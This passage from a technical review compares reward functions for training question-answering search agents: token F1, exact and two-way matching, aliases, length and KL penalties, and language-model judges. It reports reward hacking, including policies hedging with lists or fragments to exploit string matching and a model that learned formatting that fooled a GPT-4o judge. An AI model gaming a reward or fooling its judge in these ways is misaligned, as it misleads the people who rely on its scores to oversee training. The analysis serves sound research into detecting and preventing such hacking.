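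F1 came last, 4.1 points behind exact match, which agrees with the results of Xu and colleagues and disagrees with those of Song and Jayadas. But nearly a quarter of the training questions were mathematics problems, where sharing symbols with the right answer is weak evidence of being correct. Those problems may have lowered F1's result if it was used to score them too. The paper's main text also doesn't specify how Wang and colleagues scored the benchmark answers. If they used two-way matching, the model trained with two-way matching had an advantage.

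The new rule rejects some wrong answers that F1 rewards, but it lets others through with full marks:

| Reference | Answer | Acceptable? | Token F1 | Two-way match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximilian Wundt | Wilhelm Wundt | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 June 1943 | 3 June 1943 | No | 0.67 | 0 |
| Paris | Paris, France | Yes | 0.67 | 1 |
| secondary school teachers | secondary school | Yes | 0.8 | 1 |
| infrequent rain | rain | No | 0.67 | 1 |
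| 2 June 1943 | 1943 | Incomplete | 0.5 | 1 |
| Paris | Paris, Lyon or Marseille | No | 0.4 | 1 |
| Nigeria | Niger | No | 0 | 1 |

The last row occurs because the rule compares strings of characters, not whole words. Under this formula, an empty answer would also score 1, because every string contains the empty string. A program would have to exclude such cases.

Two-way matching therefore rewards both ways of hedging more than F1 does. Any list that includes the reference scores 1, and so does an answer that leaves out the uncertain part. Under F1, adding an uncertain day to "June 1943" raises the expected reward if the policy is more than 40% confident in the day. Under two-way matching, "June 1943" already scores 1 if the month and year are right, so adding a day can only lower the expected reward.

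Wang and colleagues don't report how often their model gave lists or fragments. Fan and colleagues measured something close to the rate of fragments in their test results. They rescored 35,821 answers after removing the part of the rule that accepts an answer found inside the reference. The untrained Llama model lost 457 matches, about 1.3% of its answers, and the trained model lost 132. Fragments were therefore rare, and training did not make them more common. But they describe two-way matching as their test rule and their training reward as matching against answers and aliases, so their result doesn't show what happens when a policy is trained on two-way matching.

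### Longer lists and smarter comparisons

Another approach keeps the matching rule but adds aliases to the reference answers. An answer keeps its best score against any reference, so aliases reduce false negatives such as marking "JFK" wrong when the reference is "John F. Kennedy". Fan and colleagues use aliases in their correctness reward, which gives 2 for an answer that matches a reference or alias and −1 for anything else. They also compared string matching with a model judge on 300 questions. String matching accepted 52.3% of the trained Llama model's answers, and the judge accepted 54.3%. For the untrained model, the figures were 42.0% and 44.0%. Both methods therefore measured the same improvement of 10.3 points, although similar totals can hide errors that cancel out.

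Each extra alias also gives wrong answers another chance to match. If the only reference is "Los Angeles", the answer "City of Paris" has an F1 of 0. Adding the alias "City of Los Angeles" raises its F1 to 0.57. Under substring matching, "Las Vegas" would match the alias "LA". Long alias lists are therefore safest with exact match, which requires the whole alias and nothing else.

A program can score numbers and dates more strictly by converting both answers to values and giving credit only if the values match. "56,000" then matches "56000", and "3 June 1943" no longer gets two thirds of the reward when the correct answer is "2 June 1943". The programmer still has to decide how to score an incomplete date like "June 1943", an ambiguous one like "3/6/1943" (3 June in Britain, 6 March in the United States), and a population figure that is only roughly right. Wan and colleagues documented many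 such errors but switched to a model judge instead of fixing the comparison, so their experiments don't show how much a better F1 would have helped.

### Removing bad questions

No matching rule can help when the reference answer is wrong or when a question has many right answers. Wan and colleagues began with 12,000 ordinary questions and 12,000 harder ones from a dataset called GenQAv4. They removed 62% of the ordinary questions and 39% of the harder ones during cleaning.

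They then selected questions by difficulty. They sampled 256 attempts at each question and kept it only if 2.5% to 50% of the answers were right, or 2.5% to 10% for the harder questions. That left 5,512 questions. The agent trained on them scored higher and opened web pages more often than one trained on the full mixture. But they tested cleaning and difficulty selection together, and the reward by then was a model judge's verdict, so the result doesn't show what cleaning alone would do for F1.

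The steps also overlap, because the difficulty filter removes many questions with wrong references without anyone checking the references. Even a good policy will almost never match a wrong reference. But a question like the one about where *The Beach* was filmed could pass the filter, because some attempts will name the one location listed in the reference.

Fan and colleagues separately measured the effect of difficulty selection. They started with 9,680 questions and kept 6,621, mainly those that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, plus some it had already mastered. Training on the full pool instead lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average. This suggests difficulty selection could account for much of the gain Wan and colleagues saw. But the estimate is rough, because each run used one random seed and drew only about 300 questions from its pool.

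Wang and colleagues filtered more heavily, cutting 277,000 questions to 72,000. They had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each question eight times and dropped those it always or never got right. Such filters introduce a bias when string matching decides which attempts are right. If people usually word the right answer differently from the reference, string matching marks correct attempts wrong, and the filter discards the question as too hard. The remaining questions are those where string matching works best, so a policy trained on them may get little practice with answers that vary in form.

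### Thresholds and length limits

A threshold turns F1 into a right-or-wrong reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F_1\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Giving full reward when F1 reaches a threshold τ, and none otherwise, stops GRPO from reinforcing a 19-word sentence over a 20-word one, because both fall on the same side of τ. It can also remove credit for near misses. But no value of τ suits every question, and a low one encourages lists. With τ at 0.5, a list of three cities earns the full reward if one of them is right. If four cities are equally likely, naming three instead of one raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.75, compared with 0.38 under plain F1.

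Blocking lists of two as well requires τ above 2/3, which also gives "Paris, France" a score of 0 when the reference is "Paris". Near misses in long answers can still earn a reward, since a five-word answer with one wrong word has an F1 of 0.8. With τ above 0.8, the rule is close to exact match for short answers and loses the advantage of a denser reward. These effects follow from the arithmetic and have not been tested in the F1 training runs described so far, none of which used a threshold.

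Length limits target padding directly. MASKSEARCH's penalty started too late to prevent lists. A fixed limit appears in MMOA-RAG, a system that trains three modules together: one rewrites the question into sub-questions, one selects documents and one writes the answer. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces the system, gives every module a shared reward, such as the F1 of the final answer, plus a penalty of its own:

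$$R_i=R_{\text{shared}}+P_i$$

For the module that writes the answer, *P* is −0.5 if the answer exceeds a set length and 0 otherwise. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), which adopts the same design, describes the penalty on the first module as a way to prevent too many sub-questions. With only a shared score, all three modules would get full credit for a correct final answer even if the first module generated ten sub-questions where two would do. A separate penalty lowers the reward of only the module responsible for the problem.

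The penalties are usually 0, so they do not affect the comparison between acceptable answers. However, they can make a correct answer that exceeds the length limit score lower than a wrong one. For example, if the reference is one word long, a four-word answer containing it has an F1 of 0.4. If that answer is over the limit, the penalty lowers its total to −0.1, while a short wrong answer gets 0. The module can still list candidate answers within the limit, and a limit on sub-questions may hurt performance on questions that need many steps.

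Fan and colleagues penalise the length of the whole response, including the reasoning. The penalty starts at 512 tokens and grows gradually. Responses can't exceed 1,000 tokens, so the penalty is never more than 0.48. The rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 3, so a long right answer always scores higher than a short wrong one. But the penalty doesn't discourage hedging, because naming a second city adds only a few tokens.

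### Limiting drift and deciding when to stop

The KL penalty should slow over-optimisation whatever the flaw in the reward, but its use varies widely. Wang and colleagues set the coefficient β to 0.001, and Fan and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 0.01. Wan and colleagues and Lin, Liang and colleagues left the penalty out. The argument for leaving it out, explained in the survey by Lin, Wu and colleagues, is that a model learning long chains of reasoning may have to move far from where it started.

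The KL penalty is poorly suited to short answers, because a policy can exploit F1 by changing very few words. Suppose three days are equally likely for the composer's date of birth, and the starting model leaves out the day one time in ten and guesses it otherwise. Always leaving it out raises expected F1 by 0.02. The new policy's KL divergence from the starting model is log 10, or about 2.3, so with β at 0.001 the penalty is 0.0023, about a ninth of the gain.

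With β at 0.01, the penalty would be 0.023, which is more than a complete switch would gain. But learning to search changes hundreds of tokens. If that brought the total divergence to 100, the same β would subtract a full point, equal to the reward for a perfect answer. A penalty strong enough to prevent the small exploit could therefore also prevent the model from learning to search. Fan and colleagues suggest that the KL term helped their models keep useful behaviour despite noisy rewards, but they present this as a conjecture. No study of the F1-trained search agents described so far compares different KL coefficients and tracks whether answers get better or worse as F1 rises.

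Researchers can also leave the reward as it is and monitor a different measure. They set aside some questions, score the policy on them every few steps with a measure *M* that isn't the reward, and keep the version that does best:

$$t^*=\arg\max_t M(\pi_t)$$

Here π_t is the policy after *t* training steps. If F1 keeps rising while *M* falls, the policy is probably over-optimising. The choice of *M* matters because exact match can rise just from trimming answers, and substring match gives full marks to any list that contains the correct answer. Using both, along with answer length, would catch more over-optimisation than either metric alone.

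Jayadas and colleagues similarly picked the best checkpoint of each F1 run by exact match, but they did so to compare rewards and did not use a separate set of questions for the final test. Stopping at the first decline would have ended one of their F1 runs before it recovered, so it is safer to save checkpoints, continue training and choose afterwards.

With a small test set, a slow decline in accuracy could go unnoticed for many steps. For example, with 500 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about two points. Wan and colleagues came closest to monitoring F1 training in this way. They tracked response length and a model judge's scores during training, including in a run with F1 as the reward. But they used the curves to compare training recipes and did not test whether stopping F1 training earlier would have produced a better agent.

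## Using a model judge in place of F1, or beside it

A language model can usually identify "Trojans" and "the Trojan side" as the same answer, which no string rule can do reliably. Several groups have therefore replaced F1 with a model judge, and others run a judge alongside a match score. A judge avoids most of the errors that come from wording, but it costs more to run, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

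### What a judge reads and returns

Wan and colleagues give their evaluation judge a prompt containing the question, all the references and the agent's answer, each in its own tags. The judge may accept the answer only if it means the same as at least one reference, and it can't give partial credit. They instruct it to accept paraphrases, small typos, converted units and common abbreviations of names. The judge must reject empty answers, contradictions and answers that hedge with words like "maybe", and it must not try to solve the question itself.

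A program then turns the verdict into a reward, with *q* for the question:

$$R=J(q,r,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the judge accepts the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An accurate judge gives "Wilhelm Wundt" 0 and "Trojans" 1, where F1 gives them 0.5 and 0. But the judge's reward is sparser than F1's, because all attempts in a group with no right answer tie at 0, as under exact match. These ties should be rarer than under exact match, since the judge also accepts right answers that are worded differently. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in mathematics training. At one stage, a rule-based checker found no right attempt for 50% of the questions, but the figure was 35% when language models re-marked the same attempts.

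The judge requires one call for each rollout that ends in an answer. Wan and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 64 questions per step, so a run of 320 steps required up to 163,840 calls. Each call adds a short answer and a page or two of instructions, which is little compared with what their agent's web-reading tool already sends to the same small model they used as the training judge: every page it opens, up to 20,000 tokens at a time. The extra computation would probably matter more to Jayadas and colleagues, who trained their small agent on a single machine with four GPUs.

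### Replacing F1 in a 7B agent

Wan and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter agent using GRPO with F1 as the reward. They then replaced F1 with verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, kept everything else the same, and trained each version three times. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded the answers to 1,176 test questions from ten benchmarks.

The agent trained on the judge's verdicts did much better. Wan and colleagues show this in learning curves averaged over the three runs and print no figure for the gain. Their final scores put a rough limit on it, because they made the later changes on top of the judge reward:

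| Change, in order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting point: F1, GRPO and the original questions | 61.4% |
| A judge in place of F1 | Higher, no figure given |
| RLOO in place of GRPO | Higher again, no figure given |
| Harder questions added | Slightly higher, no figure given |
| Questions cleaned and selected by difficulty | 69.9% |
| Recovery from errors at test time | 71.1% |

Training changes raised the score by 8.5 points in total. The judge accounts for only part of that gain, because the changes to the algorithm and the data also helped.

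The comparison also used a weak version of F1, whose text clean-up didn't count "56,000" as a match for "56000". The team made the swap before cleaning its questions, so the result doesn't show how F1 would do with good references. Other comparisons, including the one in MASKSEARCH, also favour a judge over word overlap, but a judge doesn't beat every string-matching rule. In LoongRL, the judge-trained model beat the F1-trained one but lost to the one trained on exact match.

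### Whether the two judges share mistakes

Wan and colleagues compared their training judge with their evaluation judge on 1,176 answers. The two agreed on 1,148 of them, or 97.62%. The researchers then read the 28 disagreements:

| Which judge was wrong | Mistake | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, the training judge | Accepted a wrong answer | 4 |
| Flash-Lite, the training judge | Rejected a right answer | 11 |
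| Flash, the evaluation judge | Rejected a right answer | 13 |

The training judge costs a fifth as much as the evaluation judge and was about as accurate on these answers, making 15 mistakes where the evaluation judge made 13. In most of the mistakes the judge was too strict, which is less dangerous than being too lenient because a policy can't exploit strictness to gain reward.

But reading the disagreements can't uncover mistakes that both models make. Both come from Google's Gemini family, and they may both score certain kinds of answer too highly. A policy trained on one judge would then get inflated scores from the other, while the F1-trained policy would not, so the gap between the two policies would look larger than it is.

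Another result makes a large effect of this kind less likely. When Wan and colleagues trained an agent with OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano as the judge, it did about as well in the Gemini-marked test. If training had exploited something peculiar to Gemini, this agent should have scored lower. The two judges could still share biases common to language models. People could check for those by marking answers from the F1-trained and judge-trained agents without knowing which agent wrote them.

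### Accepting an answer if either check passes

A judge can also work with a string rule. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QwenLong-L1*, trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about long documents. Their reward is the higher of an exact string match and a judge's verdict:

$$R=\max\big(\mathrm{EM}(a,r),\,J(q,r,a)\big)$$

Rewarding the maximum of the exact-match and judge scores is meant to avoid penalizing valid variations in wording, which exact match alone could do. An answer earns the full reward if either check accepts it, so fewer right answers go unrewarded, but more wrong ones are rewarded. Suppose exact match rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, while the judge rejects 10% and accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, the combination rejects only 3% of right answers but accepts about 6% of wrong ones. The expected reward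 is then 0.91 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, compared with 0.69 for exact match and 0.85 for the judge alone.

Taking the maximum is therefore worthwhile when the judge rarely accepts wrong answers. In *QwenLong-L1*, Wan, Shen and colleagues use Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge, a very small model they chose because comparing two answers is a fairly simple task. Tests in mathematics give some reason to doubt its accuracy. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match, and about a third of those it accepted were wrong. It may do better on names and dates, which are easier to compare than formulas. *QwenLong-L1* reports an average gain of 5.1 points for its largest model, but that gain comes from the whole training recipe, including supervised training and a gradual increase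 in document length.

Replacing exact match with F1 would make this combination worse. The judge can raise a score but never lower it, so "Wilhelm Wundt" would keep its F1 score of 0.5 even if the judge rejected it.

### Calling the judge only when matching fails

If exact match already gives 1, the judge can't change the maximum, so the program can skip the call. Huang, Zeng and colleagues built their mathematics reward this way. When the rule-based checkers they tested accepted an answer, they were right over 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Sending the rejected answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the trained policy's average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% and lengthened training by 25.7%.

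*SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud's post-training team, 2026) applied the same idea to a search agent. Its program first tries exact matching, numerical comparison and set comparison, and calls a judge when these are inconclusive. How many calls this saves depends on the policy. R1-Searcher's F1-trained model matched the reference exactly on 58% of HotpotQA questions, so more than half of its answers would need no judge. Jayadas and colleagues' small model began with under 5% exact matches, although most of its early rollouts had no answer to judge.

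*Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (2026) describes a cascade for customer-support agents that limits calls to a 32-billion-parameter judge. A small scoring model handles the clear cases, and the judge evaluates only the ambiguous ones. F1 is a poor substitute for the small model at either end of the scale because right and wrong answers can have the same score, and only an exact match is close to conclusive.

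Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, instead choose the reward by dataset, using word recall on six of their eight training sets and DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge on the other two. One of the judged datasets encourages listing candidate answers, and the other has numerical answers that can take several equivalent forms. Together, these two contain 43% of the 14,069 training questions. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, provided that someone has correctly guessed where word recall will fail.

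### Combining the verdict with F1

A judge that looks only at meaning has no reason to prefer a short answer. Zheng, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*, therefore combined a judge's verdict with F1. Their agent, SUMER, searches the record of a long conversation and answers questions about it. The reward, as printed, is

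$$R=\begin{cases}J\cdot F_1 & \text{if the agent submits an answer}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The printed formula puts the two terms side by side, which normally means multiplication. Adding them would also favour short answers but would treat mistakes differently. The table compares the product and the sum with the maximum from *QwenLong-L1*. In the last row, the judge accepts a long wrong answer that shares no words with the reference.

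| Reference | Answer | Judge | F1 | Maximum of exact match and judge | Judge × F1 | Judge + F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris | Paris, France | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximilian Wundt | Wilhelm Wundt | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Paris | A long wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The product is the strictest. It gives no reward to near misses, and little or none to a long answer that fools the judge. But it also gives none to "Trojans", which is the kind of error a judge should fix. The sum does reward "Trojans", and with an accurate judge, a right answer scores at least 1 and a wrong one almost always scores less. However, in a group with no right answer, the sum still reinforces "Wilhelm Wundt".

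Zheng, McKee and colleagues trained SUMER on one conversation and tested it on nine others. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 48.6% to 66.8%, and F1 rose from 28.1 to 48.7. The larger rise in F1 is consistent with answers becoming shorter as well as more accurate. The ablations changed the search tools but not the reward, so they don't show how much F1 contributed beyond the judge.

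### Small models trained to compare answers

*General-Reasoner* (2025) argues that large judges require too much compute for some training runs, and fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether a short answer matches the reference. *UloRL* (2025) also trains a model for this purpose, and *CoSineVerifier* (2025) does so for scientific questions that need calculation.

*TinyV* reports the benefits and overhead in the most detail. Xu, Li and colleagues collected about 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct according to two larger models. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 labelled examples and ran it only on answers the rule-based checker had rejected. This added about 6% overhead to training.

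With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a 10-point gain on one benchmark, which the team had built from answers that are hard to check. The average on the other three changed by only 0.2 points. The training questions were also drawn from those the string rule was known to misjudge. So a trained comparison model helps where the string rule often fails, but may add little elsewhere.

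All four projects trained models to reason, mostly about mathematics and science, rather than to search for names and dates. The small BERT matcher that Bulian and colleagues trained on SQuAD answers agreed with human raters about 90% of the time, so the approach could suit short factual answers. It would still have to stay accurate when a policy is trained against it.

### How policies fool judges

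Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can be a worse reward. Fine-tuning their 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recognise equivalent answers improved its accuracy on a fixed test set. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy learned to produce patterns that made the judge accept wrong answers. The best checkpoint trained with the fine-tuned judge reached 55.6%, below the 57.3% reached with the original. In separate tests, meaningless text was often enough to fool judges that write out their reasoning. Judges that return a verdict directly were more robust, and a training run with one of them showed no reward hacking. The 97.62% agreement between the two Gemini models also comes from a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't measure how accurately either model would judge a policy that had learned to exploit its weaknesses.

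A model can learn to sway a much larger judge through the format of its answers alone. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that learned to do this when trained on HotpotQA questions with GPT-4o as the judge. After about 400 steps, its score on a separate set of factual questions rose from around 5% to around 95%. In a fixed sample taken at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, no more than before training.

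Su noticed the error because the jump was sudden and none of the other 15 runs behaved the same way. Running the judge again would not have exposed it, because the judge's acceptance rate stayed between 32% and 34% over five repeats on the same answers. When GPT-4o reformatted answers from other versions of the model, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 7 to 13 points. GPT-4o may have corrected some of them, despite instructions not to change the content.

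Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt with no randomness in the verdict, and the problem did not return. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs. Requiring the agent to put a short phrase between answer tags also leaves less room for persuasive formatting, but only if something in the reward keeps the phrase short, as the SUMER product would.

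Weak judges cause more gradual failures too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to write long medical and scientific answers, which a judge marked against a checklist. At regular intervals they took the checklist items for which the model had newly earned credit and measured how many of them three stronger judges all rejected:

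| Training judge | Agreement with the stronger judges before training | Rejected credits, medical | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% to 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept climbing after the stronger judges' scores had levelled off. A common error was giving credit for meeting only part of a requirement. A judge of short answers could make the same mistake by accepting "June 1943" for "2 June 1943". But checking a short answer against a reference is much easier than marking an essay against a checklist, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a judge used in place of F1 would fail.

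An imperfect judge does not always harm training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain access-control decisions, a task in which a program can compute the true quality of every explanation. A reward based only on recall ended at 0.974 while true quality was 0.692, because the model had learned to cite irrelevant reasons. A language-model judge did no harm, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones. They argue that how often a reward prefers the worse of two answers matters most, and researchers can measure this before training. F1 makes this error when it scores "the Greek side" above the better answer, "Trojans".

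### Choosing between them

The options differ in more than accuracy:

| Reward | Accuracy | Extra cost | Reproducibility | Noticing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | Poor when wording varies | Almost none | Exact, given the code | Anyone can recompute a score, and the formula predicts many of the faults |
| Large judge from a provider | High on fixed answers | One paid call per answer | The provider may change or withdraw the model | Needs people, another judge or a string match |
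| Small judge run locally | Varies widely | Some GPU time | Nearly exact with fixed settings | Needs the same checks as a large judge |
| Exact match, then a judge | Recovers right answers, keeps the judge's false credit | Fewer calls | Same as the judge | A sudden rise in the share of reward from the judge is a warning |

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) made its judge more reproducible by running an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on fixed hardware and software, without random sampling. It then had two judges from other model families re-mark some of the results. It kept exact match for HotpotQA. Su's case shows that a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, so re-marking by other judges matters more than the fixed settings.

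Someone also has to look for new exploits throughout training. *SearchArt* runs an automated auditor over its rollouts and adds each new exploit to the auditor's instructions. It accepts an update to the instructions only if the auditor then catches at least 95% of known exploits and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of normal rollouts. F1 needs monitoring too, but its faults are easier to predict and reproduce.

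When the references are clean and each answer is a single entity, string matching and a judge may accept almost the same share of answers, as they did in the test by Fan and colleagues. This is one reason to keep F1 in that setting. Jayadas and colleagues also showed that F1 works on a small budget by using it to train a small agent.

A team that keeps F1 as the reward can still use a judge for testing, as *SearchGym* (2026) does with a 72-billion-parameter model. Because the policy never trains against the judge, it can't learn the judge's weaknesses. F1 still rewards near misses even when the reference answers are clean, so dates and long names need a stricter comparison or a judge.
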